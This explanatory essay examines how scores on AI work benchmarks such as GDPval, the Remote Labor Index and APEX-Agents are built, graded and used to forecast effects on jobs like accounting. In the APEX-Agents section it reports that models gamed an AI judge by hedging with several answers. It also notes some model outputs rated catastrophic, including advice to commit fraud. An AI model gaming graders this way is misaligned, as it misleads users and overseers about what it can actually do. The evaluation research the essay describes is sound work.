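# Using benchmarks to judge how AI will affect society

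## How a test score becomes a claim about society

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and sometimes to compare them with people. Developers and governments also cite the scores as early evidence of how AI will affect jobs, health, security and public life. For example, they use scores on office tasks to make forecasts about office jobs, and scores on laboratory questions to make forecasts about biological weapons. Getting from a score to a forecast takes several steps, any of which can fail.

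Most of the systems tested are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can put to many uses. The most familiar are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a model set up to act in steps, using tools, files and software, until it finishes a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, calls the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts "scaffolding". An agent's score therefore measures the model and its scaffolding together.

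Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another. Leading models already exceed 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, so a further gain there means little. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points to five popular benchmarks that acquired successors within two years, and warns that the successors are approaching their own limits.

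### One task, from prompt to score

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tasks in detail. A fictional law firm is closing its books for December. The firm sometimes pays a client's costs up front and recovers them later, and money it can recover belongs on the balance sheet as an asset, not among the month's expenses. The task is to check these advances against the general accounts and list anything the firm has put in the wrong place. The benchmark's makers planted an error in which the firm booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense, although an addendum among the files authorizes it to recover them.

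The conditions are the circumstances in which the agent works. It receives no list of files and has to find its own evidence, using 91 tools for reading spreadsheets, running code and operating accounting software. It can take up to 500 steps and use up to 5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The grader is a second language model, which compares the final answer with 24 yes-or-no criteria written by accountants. On a sample of 1,687 such criteria, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 97.1% of the time. The score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

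Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 spent 19 turns on the problem. It confirmed that the two sets of records agreed and suggested relabelling $2,950 of minor entries, but missed the $23,500. It met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 45.8%, though a supervisor probably wouldn't consider the job 46% done.

The remaining part, the human comparison, is thin here. Accountants wrote the reference answers, which score 100% by construction. Other experts then solved 20 of the benchmark's tasks from scratch and differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. This is good evidence that the tasks have right answers, but weaker evidence of how well an ordinary accountant would do under everyday time pressure.

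Each of these parts can change the score. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested in July 2026, met 56.4% of the criteria across 160 tasks. When only fully correct answers counted, it succeeded on 9.5% of single attempts and got 1.9% of tasks right in all eight attempts. With a budget of $1 per task, the same model scored 11.8%, and with $50 it scored 55.2%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into a single scale, cautions that the prompt, scaffold and computing power in a test often differ from those in the products people use.

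### Why anyone would start from a test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, argues that waiting to measure AI's effects directly would take too long. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Adoption rates and GDP growth are therefore useful but lagging indicators. Testing what models can do lets researchers "assess economic relevance ahead of widespread adoption". OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), written for the general public, presents this as a choice between evidence and guesswork. OpenAI sells the technology and gains from impressive results, though a model from its competitor Anthropic ranked first in that first round.

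Others apply the argument to danger as well as work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, which the American funder opened in late 2023 and closed after granting $25 million, sought tests of agents on hard, consequential tasks. High scores should lead a sceptic to take the prospect of mass automation or catastrophe more seriously, and low scores should reassure a worried expert for the time being. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning, since institutions need time to prepare, but they doubt that ordinary benchmarks supply it. Cheap automated tests run hundreds of times measure average performance, whereas a warning depends on the best an agent can do with ample money and some human help with incidental obstacles. They would add a few long, expensive trials in real settings, such as having an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store.

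Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks of its own, makes a more modest case. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), published in August, opens with whether AI can do a person's whole job and whether it is improving in the fields where a large economic effect is likely to come next. The third question is how far trailing developers lag behind the leaders in each field. The other six concern what drives capability:

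- why scores on different benchmarks rise together
- whether AI can do AI research
- whether it can learn on the fly
- how much it gains from longer thinking
- how well its training carries over to unfamiliar problems
- whether it can produce new ideas

The key word in the title is "help". For instance, Epoch AI expects benchmarks to provide some evidence about whether leading developers can earn enough to justify their spending, but probably not to settle the question.

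The early-evidence argument seems right but limited. Evidence that arrives after the event can't help anyone prepare for it, and a test result is better than an anecdote. But the argument establishes only that test results come early, not that they correctly indicate how AI will affect society. People who agree about the scores can still disagree about the effects. Open Philanthropy recounts that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts and forecasters together to debate catastrophic risks, the sceptical and worried participants made the same forecasts of benchmark progress but disagreed about what that progress would lead to.

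### Six premises

The inference from a score to an effect on society needs at least these premises:

1. The score reflects the ability it is named for.
2. The tasks represent the activity they come from.
3. The tasks add up to the job.
4. People who use the system get the benefit.
5. Enough people and organisations adopt the system for the effect to matter.
6. The outcome that researchers measure is the one society cares about.

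A forecast also assumes that the trend will continue. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved on their benchmark in a roughly straight line. Anyone who extends that line assumes that whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them at the same rate, and that the six premises will hold as well for later models as for today's. The trend in scores could continue even if the link between scores and work became weaker or stronger.

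A series of plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. For example, a tool that helps its users will spread faster.

The other 74% covers the cases where a premise fails and the score is no longer a reliable guide, which is different from the chance that nothing happens. The score may then be too high, as when an agent has practised on near-copies of the test, or too low, as when an agent runs out of budget or meets a CAPTCHA (a web page's check that a visitor is human). Epoch AI adds that if systems can improve at a task by attempting it repeatedly, tests before release will not establish an upper limit on what they can do afterwards.

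### The case of the accountants

One claim is that accountants will be replaced because a model matches them on accounting tasks. The United States employed close to 1.6 million accountants in 2024. If job losses can be inferred from test scores in any occupation, accounting should be one, because the work is digital, heavy with documents and often repetitive.

To show that the score reflects accounting ability, a tester needs problems that could not have appeared in any model's training data, and some explanation of why the models failed. Benchek and colleagues provide both. They wrote new documents, screened them against public sources, and classified 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and trouble with tools accounted for none. The sample is small and an AI judge did the classifying, but the results suggest that this score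 depends more on judgement than on the ability to use spreadsheets.

Whether the tasks represent accounting is far less clear. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on four professional accounting exams in 2023. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a more recent test by DualEntry, an accounting-software vendor, in which the best of 19 models scored 77.3% on 101 workflows. Claude Fable 5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4, yet its 56.4% is lower than either score. The scoring rules differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reader who had seen only one of them would get the wrong idea of the field. The claim requires a sample of what accountants do all week, weighted by the hours they spend on each task.

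Benchek and colleagues' sample departs from that in ways that could make scores too low or too high. They kept the hardest sets of tasks from a pool of 599 candidates, which pushes scores below what a model would get on typical work. They also left out tax and audit, and removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask a question. Knowing when to ask is a large part of a junior accountant's usefulness, so a model that wasn't tested on this may look more capable than it is.

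For a test score to support a claim about a job, the tasks tested must also add up to that job. OpenAI acknowledges that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks". An obvious way to test for this is to use a long run of connected work, in which an error in January's books is still there in June. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, built a test like this from a year of a real software company's finances, with a certified accountant as the baseline. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the 2025 models failed it. That result is now old, and current systems need the same kind of test. Even if those systems clearly failed, accountants could still lose their jobs, because an employer can split up the work, give the reconciliations to software and keep one accountant where there used to be three.

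A capable model also does not guarantee that the people using it do better work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. Among accountants, experience seems to matter. According to Stanford's business school, senior staff step in when the software's confidence drops, while juniors tend to accept its output even when the system has flagged it as uncertain, and they gain less. This complicates the replacement claim, because the people who benefit most from the tool are the ones it is supposed to make unnecessary. It also means that a model with a mediocre score could be valuable to people who use it well. Settling whether a model improves accounting work would take a trial that gave it to some teams and not others, then compared the finished books and the hours spent, including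 time spent checking.

Measuring adoption requires records of how many firms let an agent post entries to the ledger, for which kinds of work, and whether they changed their staffing afterwards. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. In Benchek and colleagues' tests, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right on all eight attempts, and such unreliability could hold firms back for some time. Low prices could have the opposite effect. With the $50 cap in place, Muse Spark 1.1 cost an average of $5.25 a run and came within four points of Claude Fable 5, which cost $32.36. A firm may well prefer a cheap system that is good enough with a human check, in which case adoption would exceed what the top score implied.

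Finally, "replaced" might mean fewer posts, lower pay or graduates being unable to enter the profession, and each needs its own data. Vacancies are one relevant measure, and so far they are evidence against the claim. *Accounting talent shortage surges* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report in which the average company had 17 open accounting and finance roles, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024. The rise is so steep that the yearly figures may not cover the same kinds of company. Even if they do, they don't refute the idea that AI can take over the work. If firms cannot find accountants, software may take over much of the accounting before anyone loses a job to it, and a count of layoffs would miss that change.

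## How benchmarks of paid work are built and scored

The accounting benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. Mercor's earlier benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's GDPval samples office work from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects. In February 2026 the best models scored about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on RLI. Depending on which benchmark they cite, people could argue that AI can already do most paid computer work or hardly any of it.

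The three benchmarks have quite different tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and summarized a few examples. In a GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet, following World Health Organization standards that the model must look up. In an APEX-Agents task, a banker values the payouts to shareholders if a company becomes a real estate investment trust, and the relevant documents are stored in the same file system as those of unrelated projects. In an RLI project, a client supplies pictures of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five animations. The freelancer who did that job reported spending 60 hours on it.

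### Choosing the work

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they took the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, stopping at about five because of their budget. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

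Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include concierges and police supervisors as well as software developers. Up to 40% of the work in any of them may happen away from a computer, and GDPval includes no tasks from that part of the work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) starting from the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical work, such as local photography, and those where the result takes time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also dropped work that an evaluator couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. That left 43 categories, and the finished benchmark has projects from 23 of them. Brand and Burnham regard the need for visible (or audible) results as the most notable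 filter, because it tilts the benchmark towards design, animation, architecture and music. Despite the benchmark's name, an RLI score therefore largely measures performance on multimedia work rather than on remote work in general.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) picked three highly paid professions for *APEX-Agents* and surveyed 227 people about how they spend their working time. Core activities such as financial modelling or legal research took up 47% of it. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. The benchmark's tasks come from the core activities, so even a perfect score would cover less than half of the working week.

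### Turning work into test items

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, any files needed, and the finished product. Other people then reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation and confirm that a colleague could do the task with the information given. OpenAI's models also screened the submissions, for example for tasks that seemed to need only five minutes' work. The process produced 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the launch scores use a published subset of 220, or five per occupation. That is enough to compare models overall, but it gives only weak support for a claim about any single occupation.

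To build RLI, Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers, at an average price of $41 each, and discarded those that were incomplete or unsuitable. They added some others, including digital work they found online and used with permission. Each of the 240 final projects has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The team keeps 230 of them private so developers can't train on them. Brand and Burnham think RLI has the advantage in realism, since most of its projects had a real client. They also wonder how much care $41 buys, and they don't know what the task writers for GDPval and APEX-Agents earned.

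To build APEX-Agents, teams of professionals acted out whole projects. One group played consultants advising a wellness company on expanding abroad. Over five to ten days, people in the roles of partner, associate and customer sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. The result is one of the benchmark's 33 "worlds", simulated offices with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. One of the shortest tasks is to calculate a single price-to-earnings ratio, but the agent must take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of annual accounts.

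While writing the tasks, the professionals could test drafts on leading agents and revise them to be harder. This lowers scores by an unknown amount, as does the selection of difficult tasks in the accounting benchmark. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much the resulting tasks differ from ordinary work.

Human working time is a rough measure of a task's size. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, according to the people who wrote them, though half of the full set take four hours or less. GDPval's tasks are worth $391 on average at the median wage for the occupation. RLI's projects average 28.9 hours and $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. A few very large jobs pull up the averages in both benchmarks.

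Vidgen and colleagues had professionals do 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch. The task writers had estimated an average of 1.70 hours per task, about a quarter more than the 1.37 hours the professionals took. The exercise also revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, which the makers fixed before checking the rest for similar problems. Freelancers may also overstate their own hours, although Brand and Burnham note that RLI's hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

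### Three definitions of success

GDPval's main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The graders come from the relevant occupation. They receive the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. For the launch, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three people graded every attempt, which makes nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since models have recognizable habits and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

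Two graders judging the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Averaging over many comparisons removes most of the noise from these disagreements, but it would not remove a preference that graders share, such as one for attractive formatting. Such a preference could affect the results, because Claude Opus 4.1, which led at launch, did particularly well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

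A win-or-tie rate of 50% is also below parity. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 14% of the contests ties, each would win 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Work that loses can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", 29% were bad or catastrophic, and in 23% the new rater preferred the model's version. Roughly 3% of the ratings were catastrophic, meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

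RLI's evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as what they had commissioned. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators now study the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, then rate the AI's version as unacceptable, as good as the professional's, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is rated as good or better.

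The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, includes a project to redesign a client's engagement ring around a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center says a client would not have accepted it.

RLI's evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. People still do the grading because an automated judge gave recent models much higher scores than human evaluators did. Evaluators also compare pairs of AI deliverables, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These ratings can show progress among models that almost always fail the main test.

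APEX-Agents uses the same kind of checklist and AI judge as the accounting benchmark, but with only about four criteria per task. The original judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements. The main score, called Pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt at a task meets every criterion. Each criterion is meant to be essential, so a valuation with one wrong number counts as unfinished work.

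As with the accounting tasks, this rule lowers the scores considerably. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash, the best performer, met 39.5% of the criteria but fully completed 24.0% of tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and 11.0% in all eight. The 40% figure might matter to someone who can check the answers and try again, while the 11% figure is more relevant to a firm that wants to leave the agent unattended.

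### The scores over time

The table gives the best published score on each benchmark at several dates. Dashes mark dates without a comparable new figure.

| Date | GDPval, win-or-tie rate | RLI, automation rate | APEX-Agents, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% | – |
| January 2026 | – | – | 24.0% (version 1.0) |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% (version 1.0) |
| April 2026 | 84.9% | – | – |
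| July 2026 | – | 15.8% | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | 68.6% (version 1.1) |
| October 2026 | – | – | 82.4% (version 1.1) |

GDPval's scores over time are the easiest to interpret because models are always compared with the same professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues first reported that models matched or beat experts on just over half of the tasks, then corrected this to just under half in the conference version of their paper. By February, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

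OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, doesn't continue this series of results because it reports figures for GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In that version, an AI judge compares models' work with that of other models, not with the professionals' work. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated above GPT-5.5, at 1,748 to 1,494, but these ratings don't measure how often either model would match a person.

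Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. Later models may score slightly higher on such tasks because a model with web access can look up what happened.

RLI has 240 projects, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is an increase from about 6 completed projects to about 38. (The Center first reported 16.1% in its newsletter *AISN #76* and has since corrected the figure.) Each additional success adds 0.4 percentage points, so small differences between the early models mean very little.

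The test conditions also changed considerably. In the original runs, agents had one hour per project and few relevant programs. In July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

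Some of the improvement therefore comes from the scaffold and the budget. These affect comparisons within the July round less. In that round, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but the Center set the caps so that few projects would reach them, and it is hard to attribute a near doubling to budget alone. It is also reasonable to count gains from better scaffolds, since paying users benefit from them.

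APEX-Agents scores from before and after September should not be joined into one series. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had learned to hedge by giving several answers to questions with one right answer. The judge would then mark the criterion as met because the right answer was among them. A banker's boss would not usually accept a valuation that gave separate cases for the mean and the median and left the boss to choose.

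Version 1.1 gives hedged answers a score of zero. It also has a new judge, a smaller set of 240 tasks, and extra information in the files so that each task has only one correct answer. Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The new judge wrongly fails 8.0% of correct items, compared with 5.3% for a plainer version of the judge.

A fall or rise in scores between the two versions could come from any of these changes. The last scores for version 1.0 don't solve the problem either. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.7% for banking tasks, but gives the average share of criteria met as its ranking measure, whereas the original paper ranked models by Pass@1. The published scores do support a rise within each version, from 24% to 30% on the old one within weeks and from 68.6% to 82.4% on the new one. Mercor's *APEX newsletter*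 reports the 82.4% score, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with a margin of 4.3 points either way. Models solve fewer tasks consistently. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models in September, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its attempts.

### Why one generation of models scored 74% and 4%

The February gap remains when the same model is compared across all three tests. GPT-5.2, tested on all three within a few months, scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, 23.0% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on RLI.

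Brand and Burnham point to several differences between GDPval and RLI, most obviously the type of output. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or Microsoft Office files, which language models handle well. RLI projects call for 3D models, videos and musical arrangements, and language models are weaker at visual and audio work. RLI projects also involve a lot of fiddly detail, which is partly why they take people so long.

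Tools could explain some of the gap too. RLI's agents used a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use free substitutes. In another set-up, agents had to generate video with a separate model that garbled any text on screen. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understated what models could do, because its 79 tools were mostly unfamiliar wrappers around software that the models already knew how to use. They expect that a coding agent such as Claude Code would do better.

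In later results, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of RLI projects, even with a day per project and the improved scaffold. Poor tools may still have lowered its RLI score, but they can't plausibly account for a gap of nearly 80 points.

Scores on the three benchmarks don't follow task length. RLI's projects take people four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and came in the middle. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on RLI's longer projects than on its shorter ones. Having to find the right documents among many irrelevant ones helps to explain the APEX-Agents result. It can't explain RLI's low scores, because RLI, like GDPval, supplies only what the task needs.

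The benchmarks also differ in how they are graded. APEX-Agents fails an answer that misses a single criterion, so its scores are lower than they would be with partial credit. GDPval and RLI are graded more similarly than they appear, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's. Raters considered the work acceptable in about half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, so a rule based on acceptance alone would have raised its score. Brand and Burnham raise the opposite concern, that GDPval's graders may have been swayed by appearances instead of judging as paying customers would, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Still, the kind of work seems to explain most of the gap between GDPval and RLI, and their scores are better read as results for two kinds of work than as competing estimates of the same quantity.

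### From success rates to savings

A success rate doesn't translate directly into money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when a client uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project ÷ total cost using people)

In an invented example, freelancers charge $200, $600 and $1,000 for three projects, and an AI agent completes only the $200 project, for $20. The automation rate is one in three, or 33%. The three projects used to cost $1,800 and now cost $20 + $600 + $1,000 = $1,620, so autoflation is 1 − 1,620/1,800, or 10%. If the agent had completed only the $1,000 project for the same $20, the automation rate would still be 33%, but autoflation would be 54%. This difference matters for RLI because half its projects cost $200 or less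 and a few cost more than $10,000.

Autoflation makes AI look cheaper than it would be for a real client. The formula treats the AI's cost for a failed project as infinite, so it counts the freelancer's price and omits the money spent on the failed attempt. In the example, including $20 for each of the two failed projects would reduce the saving from 10% to 7.8%. The formula also omits the time someone spends checking which of the three deliverables is acceptable.

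Patwardhan and colleagues include that time in an appendix to the GDPval paper. They imagine a professional who lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, w the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H the time the professional would need alone. On the 220 tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109.

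GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was roughly 4.5 minutes, and its success rate was 39%. The total time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12, which means the professional works 12% faster with the model. The older GPT-4o was quicker than GPT-5 but succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so using it raised the total to 464 minutes, an hour more than doing the task without help.

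The model saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R. With these averages, the success rate has to exceed about 28% for GPT-5 to do so. If reviewing GPT-5's work had taken a little over two and a half hours instead of 109 minutes, using it would have saved no time. At an 85% success rate, with everything else unchanged, the speed-up would be about 2.3. Even a perfect, instantaneous model would raise it only to 3.7, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking.

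These figures depend on some crude assumptions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula penalizes repeated attempts too heavily, since a person would adjust the prompt and get faster at reviewing. It also leaves out the checking of human work, which firms also do. A professional would often fix a mediocre draft instead of starting again.

Other omissions make the model look better. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes and assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad, although GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. It would be a mistake to treat 1.12 as a forecast of anyone's productivity. The finding more likely to last is that once models are fast and cheap, most of the remaining cost is in checking their work and redoing what they got wrong.

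### What a one-shot task leaves out

In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one prompt and works alone until it hands in a result, with nobody to answer questions or comment on a draft. The instructions for APEX-Agents forbid asking for clarification. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with the client, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication, unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's proprietary software. Brand and Burnham add that none of the tests places the work inside a wider business, with policies and a strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. They expect agents that score higher to be more useful, mainly in that people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their day checking the results.

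The experts who graded GDPval's tasks rated 89% of them as well specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect at work, which suggests that the instructions are realistic. But a request is often clear because someone has already worked out what was needed, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval doesn't test that earlier work.

The researchers ran one experiment with less context, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set and a single model from 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

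The revised APEX-Agents provides newer evidence of the same weakness. Some of its tasks can't be answered correctly without a preference or convention mentioned in an email or chat, and the instructions tell the models it may be there. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did so in only about 15%, although both scored significantly better when they looked.

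## Whether a score measures the ability it is named for

Models scored higher on APEX-Agents when they hedged their answers, but they were no better at banking or law. This is a failure of construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability the testers mean to measure.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) defines two other properties for AI systems. A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and it has predictive validity if its scores forecast a separate outcome, such as the reviews that users give a chatbot. A test can have both of these properties without construct validity. For example, an employer might judge how well applicants write by giving them a spelling test. They might get the same marks every week, even though the test doesn't measure writing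 ability. The marks might also predict who gets promoted, if careful people tend to do well at both spelling and their jobs.

AI tests can be unreliable. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the test settings. Using the same settings everywhere would make the score more repeatable, but it wouldn't show that the questions measure scientific ability.

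### Validity belongs to the conclusion

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called it naive to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," they wrote. Many specialists in educational testing now hold this view, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies it to AI.

Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. From its score, one person concludes that it can also do the exercises in a linear algebra textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The claim about the textbook goes only a little beyond what the score shows. The claim about expert reasoning goes much further, because such reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which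 the contest barely tests.

The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. Researchers can measure accuracy on textbook exercises directly, or show that Olympiad scores predict it. Mathematical reasoning is harder to measure because it is a construct, an abstract ability that people have to infer from behaviour. Salaudeen and colleagues want a test of a construct to cover the main parts of the ability, and its scores to agree with other tests of it and not track something unrelated, such as memorization.

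Their main example is GPQA, the larger question set that GPQA Diamond comes from. Experts wrote its questions, and experts in a field do much better on that field's questions than people outside it. This supports the claim that a high-scoring model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim that the model has general reasoning ability would need far more evidence.

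Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, takes a similar view of GDPval. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that a near-perfect score should count as evidence that AI can do self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work, but that it would be foolish to expect automation to follow. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that such careful readings are difficult because, although a model that does well on a test will probably do well on very similar tasks, it is hard to say which tasks are similar enough.

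Some psychologists, including Denny Borsboom and colleagues, treat validity as a property of the test rather than something that depends on the claim. For a test to be valid under their definition, the attribute it is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause the differences in scores. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, starts from that definition.

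The claim-based view seems more practical for forecasting social effects, since employers, journalists and regulators draw different conclusions from the same score. But Borsboom's demand for a cause is a useful warning, because if nobody knows why Olympiad scores predict textbook scores, the link could disappear when developers change how they train their models.

### An old criticism

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a change in what researchers used benchmarks for. In the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data, and a referee scored them. The tasks were narrow and practical, so people could check whether the test resembled the real use.

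Later benchmarks kept the format but were meant to measure much broader abilities. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the standard measure of progress in machine vision. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, has "general language understanding" in its name. Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that supposedly contains everything in the world but has rooms for arbitrary categories, such as carrots. They argue that the makers used whatever tasks were easily available instead of choosing them based on a theory of vision or language. Adding more tasks chosen this way doesn't make a benchmark a measure of general ability.

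Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and history supports them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test questions should be kept secret, but researchers put them online and competed on them repeatedly, as Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. ImageNet still identified the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. A flawed test can identify the better method even if its scores don't mean what people say they mean.

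### What reviews of benchmarks have found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of construct validity. It started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an AI screen cut these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered a set of questions about each.

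Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from readily available datasets.

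Scores can be especially misleading when the questions were written for people. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score wouldn't predict how well a language model calculates with large numbers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues more generally that many conditions for validity depend partly on who or what is taking the test.

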